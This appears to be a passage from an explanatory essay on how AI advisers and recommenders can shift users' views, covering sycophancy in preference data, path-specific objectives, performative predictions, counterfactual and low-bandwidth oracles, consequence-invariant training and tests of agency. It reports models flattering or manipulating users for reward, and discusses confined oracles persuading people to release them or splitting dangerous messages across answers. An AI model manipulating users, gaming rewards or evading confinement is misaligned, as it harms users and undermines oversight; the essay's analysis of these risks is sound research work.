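It is less clear how much of this comes from people rewarding flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human ratings and separated appropriate agreement with the user from inappropriate agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

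The results depended heavily on whose ratings were used. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset built from the judgements of people in five countries, the less agreeable answer had a 2.3-point advantage. This weakens the claim that human feedback always teaches flattery, and suggests that developers can reduce the problem by choosing whose ratings to use and how to ask for them. But the comparison measures only agreement with what users already think, which is one way to win a good rating, and doesn't test whether the answers changed the users.

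Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This matters for the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, because a model that sees a user's history while learning from her ratings can learn what works on people like her. Training on the ratings of anonymous paid workers can teach a model only what works on people in general.

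Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts this risk and still argues for personalised training. A model trained on average preferences serves people with minority preferences badly, and Gârbacea regards pressing everyone towards the majority as a form of manipulation too. Gârbacea proposes personalising features such as tone and level of detail freely, keeping factual accuracy the same for everyone, and adding safeguards for sensitive topics. Ruth's adviser would be hard to place in this scheme because it has to consider her tolerance for risk to give useful advice, but its answers could also change that tolerance.

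### Removing the reward for changing the user

A different approach is to train the system so that it gains nothing by changing the user's views. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" states, parts of the world for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which deliberate action could easily harm. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The approach does not require specifying which beliefs the person should have.

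They draw the causes and effects as a graph. An action a can affect the reward directly, or it can affect the delicate state Z, which then affects the reward. Ordinary training counts both paths. A path-specific objective removes the path through Z by scoring the action as if Z had developed in the way it would have after some default action ā:

- ordinary objective: U(a, Zₐ)
- path-specific objective: U(a, Z_ā)

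If the default in Bob's case is to do nothing, Z_ā is natural Bob at every step. Ten steps of conspiracy content would turn him into a contented conspiracy theorist and score 800 under the ordinary objective. The path-specific objective scores all ten steps by natural Bob's view, for a total of −1,000, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The system therefore leaves him alone, without anyone having to specify that conspiracy theories are bad for him.

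In the paper's example, an agent is fetching an ice cream. It can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river to clear a short path worth 10. Ordinary training teaches it to push. If the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

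That flexibility is a problem when the delicate state is someone's mind. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, and before every step the system predicts anew how his views would develop from their current state. It scores each step by the views he holds at that step, so showing him more content gets +100 and stopping gets −100. The system therefore shows him more content at every step, and Bob remains a conspiracy theorist.

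To use the method, a designer has to know a good deal:

- **Which states are delicate.** If Ruth's beliefs count, the adviser gains nothing by misleading her about risk, but it also gains nothing by teaching her why fees matter.
- **How causes and effects connect.** Experiments alone cannot generally separate the effect that runs through the user from the rest once there is more than one step. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.
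- **What would have happened otherwise.** The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, estimate how people's views usually drift, or freeze the views as they are now. Freezing them is the easiest, but it brings back the lock-in that comes with scoring by the initial view.

For a recommender system, a plausible default might be to show articles at random. Ruth's adviser has no equally obvious default.

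The method also assumes that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

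Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influence from many directions. Ruth's views on risk may be less stable if most of what she reads about investing comes from one adviser. An adviser with no incentive to influence her could still move her from 5 to 7 just by giving good answers to her repeated questions about growth.

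## Predictions that make themselves true

A developer could avoid training on approval by scoring the adviser only on whether its answers turn out to be true. Ruth's ratings would not affect its score, so it would gain nothing by flattering her. But some of her questions are about what she or other people will do. The adviser's answers can change what people do, and it is scored only after they have done it.

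Suppose Ruth asks her adviser how much she will save next month. Without asking, she would have saved $600, but she treats the forecast partly as a target, so a higher figure leads her to save more. Some forecast will exactly match what she then saves. That forecast earns a perfect score even though she would have saved a different amount without the forecast, and the bank statement she uses to check the adviser will match it.

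### Forecasts that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A self-fulfilling prediction is a performative prediction that becomes accurate because people heard it and acted on it. Other performative predictions are self-defeating. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, mentions traffic forecasts, which can send so many drivers down the recommended road that they jam it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions medical forecasts, which may be made to help prevent the predicted illness.

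Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give a simple numerical rule for a partly self-fulfilling prediction. An oracle forecasts a company's profit, and investors and customers react to the forecast:

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × prediction

The undisturbed profit is what the company would have earned if nobody had seen a forecast. Suppose it is 6. If the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people read it. A forecast p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5, 75% higher than the undisturbed profit.

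If Ruth's saving followed the same rule, a forecast of $600 would lead her to save $780, and only a forecast of $1,050 would come true. Most people are probably less suggestible than that, and saving more may be good for her. But if she had asked how much she would spend, the same rule would lead her to spend $780 after a forecast of $600.

### Retraining on the effects of earlier answers

Developers usually cope with performative predictions by retraining. They collect the latest outcomes, fit the model to them, deploy it and repeat. Applied to the company, with each new prediction equal to the last observed profit, this gives:

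| Round | Prediction | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 10.50 | 0 |

In each round the model only fits the most recent data, and nobody has told it to raise profits. A developer watching the error column would see a steadily improving model.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, as when the company's forecast is 10.5. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the training loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. If each extra unit of predicted profit added more than one unit of actual profit, the company's forecasts would grow without limit.

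Hardt is more optimistic about retraining. He studies outcomes with the same form as the company rule, where one part is beyond the model's influence (the "stable signal") and another depends on its prediction. Even when the model's influence is very strong, retraining can recover the pattern in the stable signal if the developer adds a large enough penalty on big predictions. Under the company rule, retraining needs no penalty, and every company ends up at 1.75 times its undisturbed profit, so the forecasts still rank the companies correctly.

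That changes if some companies are more sensitive to forecasts than others. A second company has an undisturbed profit of 8, and the prediction counts for 0.2 instead of 0.6. Its forecast settles at 5.6/0.8 = 7. Without forecasts, the first company would have earned less than the second, but with them it earns 10.5 and ranks higher.

Hardt also shows how a developer could detect the influence. If its strength is constant, the developer can calculate it by dividing one change in the prediction by the previous change. Three successive predictions are enough, and here they give (8.88 − 7.80) / (7.80 − 6.00) = 0.6. The method fails if the stable part or the strength of the influence drifts between rounds, and both probably would for someone like Ruth, whose income and habits change.

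### When an honest forecast doesn't score best

In the company example, retraining ends with a forecast that is true once people have read it. Choosing forecasts by their scores after publication can give a different result.

Developers use proper scoring rules to get honest probabilities. The loss that language models minimise when they learn to predict text corresponds to one of these rules. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event.

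Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that forecast. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast scores worse than another. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that stops short of complete certainty is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

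Their example of a bank run shows how this could matter. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. One common rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Applied to this formula, it gives:

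| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank probably survives. A forecast that a run is certain scores best. It slightly overstates the danger, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by more than the overstatement worsens it.

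Retraining would avoid the false forecast of certainty, but the first forecast would determine what happens to the bank. Repeated retraining moves a first forecast of 55% down to 10% and one of 65% up to 90%.

A better scoring rule helps only in some cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design rules whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as one likes, for yes-or-no questions where there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Even a rule that guaranteed honesty would not determine whether to forecast 10% or 90%.

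These results describe which forecasts a score favours. Whether a system produces those forecasts depends on how its developers train and select it. A model fitted once to records from before anyone read its forecasts gets no extra score for causing a bank run.

### People who adapt to a prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment with real people in which a set of predictions became more accurate without being changed. The experiment was based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

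In the first two studies, 41 to 45% of people who thought an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B, compared with 15 to 26% of those who thought a random device had filled it. The participants didn't know what the AI had predicted when they chose, so they weren't responding to a particular prediction. Many reasoned differently because they thought a prediction existed.

In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's supposed prediction after each one. These predictions were fixed. One group always saw that they would take only Box B, and the other that they would take both boxes. Across the two groups, the share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The rise came from the group with the two-box prediction, where fewer and fewer people took Box B alone.

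A fairly ordinary explanation is that Box B was always empty in that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing in that round, and people learned to stop. The prediction was still self-fulfilling, because it caused the box to be empty. But this is stronger evidence that people adapt to the consequences of a prediction than that they obey it. In the other group, the share taking only Box B hardly changed.

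The participants weren't misled about the AI's accuracy, which they estimated at about 58% throughout. The danger is greater for someone who sees only the rising accuracy figures and concludes that the system is getting better at predicting people's choices. The effect also occurs with human predictions. In a third study, which used hypothetical decisions such as whether to attend another job interview, people gave up an extra benefit in 27% of cases when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when they thought a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

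### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose removing the reward for influence by scoring an answer only when nobody has seen it. They call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as next quarter's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. Usually the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read o.
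3. Occasionally, at random, the answer goes to an automated system instead and no person ever sees it. This is an erasure event, E. The automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next. When the answer earns a reward, nobody has read it, so it can't have changed F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where its answer goes unread.

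Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is as intelligent as it could be and that some message would persuade people to release it from confinement. Under the new reward, the oracle gains nothing by sending that message, so the argument doesn't rely on it being weak or well-meaning.

The test of the learning part of the idea used a small neural network and 26 fictional companies with undisturbed profits from 0 to 25. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero on answers that nobody read, but not on answers that people read, because the company rule still applied. A perfectly trained network predicts 6 for the company that would earn 6 undisturbed, but after people read the forecast, the company earns 7.8. In general, actual profits are 30% above the forecasts that people read.

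The design depends on several conditions:

- The automated scoring must be impossible to manipulate.
- The question must have an answer that a machine can check. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to be ready to carry out the treatment and record the result even when they never see the forecast.
- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its answer would then describe a world influenced by the second.

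The oracle is also slow to train because it learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred were erased, Ruth's adviser would have to answer a hundred questions to get one training example.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer went unread, when the person who asked does read it. This is a serious flaw for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn. The same kind of prediction could be useful to Ruth, because $600 is what she would save without the forecast, and comparing that with what she does save would show how much the forecast had influenced her.

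But each erasure removes only one answer. By her twentieth question, Ruth has read most of the previous nineteen answers, and they have affected how she saves. An accurate forecast of what she would do without the twentieth answer includes all that earlier influence.

### Limiting what the oracle can answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. People read its answer every time. If it has to name the stock that will do best next week, it could earn a reward of

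R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one, so the best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The list protects against messages that are dangerous in themselves, since a company's name is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI. But a harmless-looking answer can still come true because the oracle gave it. Suppose two companies would earn 7 and 6 if the oracle said nothing, and naming a company raises its earnings by 30%. If the oracle names the first company, that company earns 9.1 and comes top. If it names the second, that company earns 7.8 and beats the first company's 7. Either answer would get full marks, so the oracle's choice decides which company wins.

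Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The reward must also depend on only one answer. If it depended on later questions too, the oracle could gain by spreading a harmful message over a series of individually safe replies.

Several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits, one of 32 possible answers, is safe. Two oracles that give five bits each could together produce any of 1,024 answers, and nobody has checked those combinations. If people can't score the first oracle before running the second, each might gain by contributing half of a dangerous message.

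For a financial adviser, the list would limit explanations as well as manipulation. Ruth could ask whether fees matter and get a "yes", but the system couldn't explain why, and that explanation would help her judge its next answer.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, and tries to keep the oracle from choosing which influence to have. For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announced a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that probability would become correct. An oracle that had to give a single number would therefore be choosing which of these came true, using some criterion that wasn't in her question.

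The proposal is to report a set of probabilities, C, chosen by a rule laid down in advance. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle reports C. The founder might take only part of the answer seriously, so the rule considers every smaller set C′ inside C and requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The answer must contain exactly the probabilities that result from the different ways of reading it. The empty set stands for giving no answer, so the answer always includes the baseline, which is the chance of success without a forecast.

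Several sets may pass this test, and the oracle must report the smallest. It can find this set by starting with the baseline, adding the result of announcing it, then adding the results of every answer it could form from the numbers collected so far, and repeating that last step. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty, though some cases need a technical change to include the values that an endless sequence approaches. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

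The answer is easier to use if it has to be an interval. The interval runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach starting from that baseline. This assumes that higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, that small changes in the forecast don't cause jumps in the outcome, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce. With a baseline of 0.4, the founder's answer would be 0.1 to 0.4. Similar reasoning gives 6 to 10.5 for the company and $600 to $1,050 for Ruth.

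The oracle now has nothing to choose, but its answer still changes what Ruth does. If she aimed for the middle of the range, $825, the company rule would have her save 420 + 495 = $915. The answer would be correct, since $915 is inside the range, and she would have saved $315 more than if she hadn't asked.

The designers also keep some discretion, because they have to choose between two rules. The smallest answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline leads down to 0.1, although either value would come true if announced. Heitzig offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-fulfilling value and gives 0.1 to 0.9. Both rules need estimates of how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives, so no outcome will show whether those estimates were right. Heitzig leaves open how to make them.

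### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's Scientist AI design is meant to keep the system from acquiring any preference among the effects of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal, notes that even a purely predictive system might effectively choose between self-fulfilling answers, and it combines several precautions. The model learns from a fixed dataset and has no contact with the world during training. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, which leaves no room for choice. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

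A user could also ask what would happen if the answer had no influence on reality, as with the counterfactual oracle. But if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, its probability is zero, and any probability conditioned on it becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so the system would again be free to choose among answers. As a further safeguard, a second copy of the system could judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. The proposal presents these arguments as informal and calls for more research on how agency might still emerge.

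Bengio and colleagues made the central requirement more precise in July 2026. In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deploying an answer never influence which model is selected. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or choose a model because of what its answers cause, or because of what anyone predicts or hopes they will cause. The model can still learn to predict those effects. For example, it could answer "What would the company earn if we published a forecast of 10.5?" without being rewarded for the effects of publishing that forecast.

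The formal version uses symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and the system's starting assumptions treat them as equally likely, training must work the same way when someone swaps their labels, so it can't favour either one. Bengio and colleagues prove that their training target, the Bayesian posterior, has this symmetry. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follows from the starting assumptions and the dataset.

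An example is a counter that moves left or right at random, where forecasting "right" makes a move to the right more likely. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would change the target to −5. It could still steer the counter towards 0, which stays the same under the swap. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has.

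A trained model will only approximate the ideal target, so the safety argument also has to cover imperfect models. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous models among models with a similar training loss, measured before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one model in a million were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous model would be at most 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed in practice.

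The proof is simple if we accept that the multiplier is limited. The conclusion depends mostly on the argument that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes, such as a safety filter repeatedly passing messages that damage users' mental health. They imagine 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If one model in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration. Independence is doubtful because one learned tendency to underestimate a certain risk could produce thousands of similar mistakes.

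The theorem covers misalignment within the predictor. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and agents that someone builds around the predictor. It also has little bearing on gradual changes in what Ruth wants. If accurate answers about growth move her risk tolerance from 5 to 7, the adviser has made none of the mistakes that the argument relies on counting.

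A separate safety check, called the guardrail, could help. It blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. But the designers would have to specify Ruth's shift as a harm, which again requires judging which changes in a person are bad.

The design still has to deal with forecasts that make themselves true. A forecast q is consistent if the predictor would still give q after taking its publication into account:

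q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q(y | x) is the predicted probability of y in situation x, and "do" means that someone sets the published forecast to q. The predictor itself doesn't choose between consistent forecasts. That falls to surrounding software, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, it could publish 10% instead of 90%. This steers depositors on purpose, though at least someone could read the criterion and object to it. (Heitzig suggests the smallest-set rule as an alternative for this step.)

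### Choosing the next model by its results

These precautions can fail if a developer compares models by their accuracy in use. Suppose two models forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6 without a published forecast. One predicts 6 and the other 10.5. The first is exactly right on records from before anyone published forecasts, but in a live trial it is wrong by 1.8 and the second is exactly right. A developer who picks the more accurate model in the trial therefore picks the one that moves the company's profit further from 6, even if both models learned from a fixed dataset and neither had any incentive to influence anyone.

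Automated selection can do the same thing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines population-based training, in which several models learn in parallel and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst fifth. If a model's outputs change the data it receives next, this procedure can directly favour models whose outputs make that data easier to handle.

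Bengio and colleagues rule this out by forbidding developers to choose between saved versions of a model based on errors measured after deployment. They allow later observations in the dataset for a future model. Allowing these seems hard to avoid, because a financial adviser that never learned about recent events would soon be useless, but it lets earlier answers influence later models.

If the records show that the company earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6, the next model might learn how much the forecast contributed. If they show only the 7.8, the model will treat it as what the company would earn without a forecast, and the forecasts will start climbing towards 10.5. Separating Ruth's own habits from the adviser's influence would require records of which decisions she made after getting an answer, and after a year of regular questions she might have made few decisions without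 one.

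## Whether a tool that steers its user is an agent

Ruth's adviser can change what she asks for because its training rewarded doing so, because its forecasts come true once she reads them, or because its answers are good. In each case it waits for her question and leaves the trading to her, as Karnofsky's tool would. But if it picks its words for their effect on Ruth, it is an agent, and Karnofsky's reasons for trusting a tool don't apply to it.

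It is hard to say when a system counts as choosing its words for their effects. An answer may influence the user by accident, or because training favoured answers that influence similar people. The system may also be working towards an effect during the conversation, and changing its approach when one fails. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of agency, which classify these cases differently.

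### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what something will do:

- **The physical stance:** work out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics.
- **The design stance:** assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock.
- **The intentional stance:** treat it as a rational agent. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

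Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can use the intentional stance to predict that the program won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett held that for a system to have beliefs and desires, it is enough that this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations.

Dennett answered the objection that this seems to make everything an agent. For example, one could explain why a lectern never moves by describing it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that this description has no predictive value, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

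A harder objection is that the test seems to depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and sufficiently intelligent Martians might predict human beings from physics alone. Dennett thought the Martians would still miss real patterns in human behavior. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. Someone who tracked only the movements would not see what they have in common. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

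Dennett also thought some systems support much richer descriptions than others. A thermostat has so few connections to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. A system with more senses, more knowledge and more ways to act would fit fewer roles, so an observer could say much more precisely what its beliefs were about.

Dennett's intentional stance is useful for describing the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful choices only in simulated users who would reward it for doing so. Someone could have predicted this by assuming that the model aimed for good ratings, but not by assuming that it aimed to help people. By Dennett's standard, the first assumption therefore describes the model better. But this doesn't show whether the model would change its behaviour if users started rewarding something else.

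### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

They give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

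0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Changing either the ice or the cheese can reverse the best choice:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learns about either change from repeated trials will start going left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

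Further experiments can show what the mouse is trying to get. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adjusting to the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse stops adapting when its choices have no effect at all. Otherwise the change in its behaviour might have some other cause.

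A developer could apply the same reasoning to Ruth's adviser. Suppose the adviser gives confident answers, which users like, but users later come to dislike confidence. If the adviser becomes more tentative once it can learn this, and would not have done so if its answers had no effect on users, then it was using confidence to win approval.

The thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would work. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its creation process.

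They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If different actions had earned rewards, training would have produced a different policy. Once developers freeze the policy, it generally keeps taking the actions it learned even if they no longer work. The training process therefore passes the test, while the frozen policy usually fails.

### When a system gains by changing someone

A system might adapt to many things without using Ruth's opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines influence incentives more precisely, one variable at a time. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can affect its score by using its decision to change that variable.

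The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. Let D be the system's decision, X the variable and U the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to control X is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path

D → X → U

The incentive is actually present if, for every optimal policy π* and given what the system observes,

E_π*[U(X_d)] ≠ E_π*[U]

Here U(X_d) is the score the system would get if it made its best decision but X took the value it would have had after some other decision, d.

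Suppose a recommender can show political or apolitical posts, and political posts change the user's opinions in a way that makes her click more. With invented numbers:

| Posts she sees | Posts that shaped her opinions | Clicks per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Apolitical | 9 |
| Political | Apolitical | 8 |
| Political | Political | 12 |

The recommender gets the most clicks, 12, by showing political posts. Those posts would get only 8 clicks if the user had the opinions she would have formed from seeing apolitical posts, so the other 4 come from changing her opinions. Without that change, apolitical posts would get more clicks.

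Side effects don't count as incentives. Every answer might raise Ruth's tolerance for risk, but if the adviser's score doesn't depend on her tolerance, the adviser has no incentive to raise it. A system trained only on fixed records, as in the Scientist AI design, could therefore steer her without this incentive. The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, or whether a particular trained system has learned to act on it.

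Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change its user's opinions by scoring it on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences would make the predictions, so changing her opinions would not raise its score.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later showed how this could fail. Ordinary click records already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people, so a user model trained on them would include that influence in its predictions. If people had reacted to the posts differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the recommender would have learned to show different posts. The recommender would still be adapting to its own influence, although the diagram shows no path from changed opinions to its score. The 2021 paper had warned against building this influence into the predictions, and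 suggested training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

### Four systems that change people

Suppose many people buy shares in November because they read in a printed almanac that prices usually rise in December. The almanac has changed what they do, and perhaps share prices too. But its text would stay the same even if the advice started losing them money. Attributing goals to the almanac doesn't help anyone predict its contents, because they can just read it. A publisher who rewrites each edition to sell more copies, however, would change the advice if readers wanted something else, so the almanac and its publisher together pass the causal test.

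A recommender that developers keep retraining on clicks does something similar without waiting for a new edition. If users start clicking on calmer posts, the next version will show more of them. Retraining is part of how the deployed system works, so there is little reason to exclude it when deciding whether the system is an agent. If developers score the recommender on later clicks as well as the current one, it also has an incentive to change users' opinions.

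Developers trained the frozen chatbot on users' approval and then stopped updating it. Suppose it learned to flatter people, and Ruth has since grown tired of flattery. If it can't use her reactions to change its approach, it will keep flattering her, even though it no longer has a score to raise. It therefore fails the causal test. The training that produced it passes, because during training the chatbot could raise its score by changing how users felt.

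The last case is a chatbot that adapts its persuasion within a conversation. Its developers may have frozen it too, but each reply depends on the conversation so far, including evidence of what has worked. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from a prompt. They suggest that a model that adapts its answers to a user's political leanings might have the goal of pleasing the user or getting more reward.

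Reacting to the user isn't enough to make a chatbot an agent, since a thermostat reacts to the temperature. A developer could run a stricter test with two groups of simulated users, one that becomes more willing to buy a fund when reassured and one that becomes less willing. If the chatbot tries reassurance on both groups and stops only with the second, it is adapting to the effects of its words. If it follows a fixed script, such as offering statistics after any objection, it is more like the thermostat.

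| System | Do goals help predict it? | Would it adapt as deployed? | Would it adapt if its creation process counts? | Could it gain by changing people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed almanac | No | No | Yes, if the publisher follows sales | No, though its publisher could |
| Recommender retrained on clicks | Yes | Yes, through retraining | Yes | Yes, if later clicks count |
| Frozen chatbot trained on approval | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, during training |
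| Chatbot that adapts its persuasion | Yes | Yes, within a conversation | Yes | Yes, if its objective depends on the change |

Passing these tests doesn't make a system harmful. A tutoring chatbot that tries a diagram when a formula fails is adapting to change what the student understands. If the student can then solve new problems and spot the tutor's mistakes, she is better able to oversee it than before.

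### Inherited agency

Many people would object to a definition under which a thermostat is part of an agent. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one reader argued that people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to include the process that made them. He preferred another word, such as "consequentialist". Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of saving its queen, and doubted that these questions have objective answers.

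One of the researchers replied that a reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a kind of decision by evolution. Similarly, a thermostat "inherits its agency" from the people who designed it. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, and said his ideas on this were only half developed.

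Giving this reply means accepting much of the objection, since it separates systems that adapt from systems that only carry the results of earlier adaptation. The creation process is still worth examining, though. A thermostat's designers know what they want it to do, but a company that trains a chatbot on approval may never have wanted it to flatter anyone. Looking only at the company's intentions or at the frozen chatbot would then not explain where the flattery came from.

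The distinction also matters for fixing the problem. Suppose the company adds a warning that makes Ruth suspicious of confident claims. A chatbot that can't adapt will keep making them, so the warning may work. A chatbot that adapts within the conversation might switch to modest claims that persuade her just as well. Retraining on ratings could produce the same switch in the next version. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data, the model learned to talk people out of bookings instead of lying about them.

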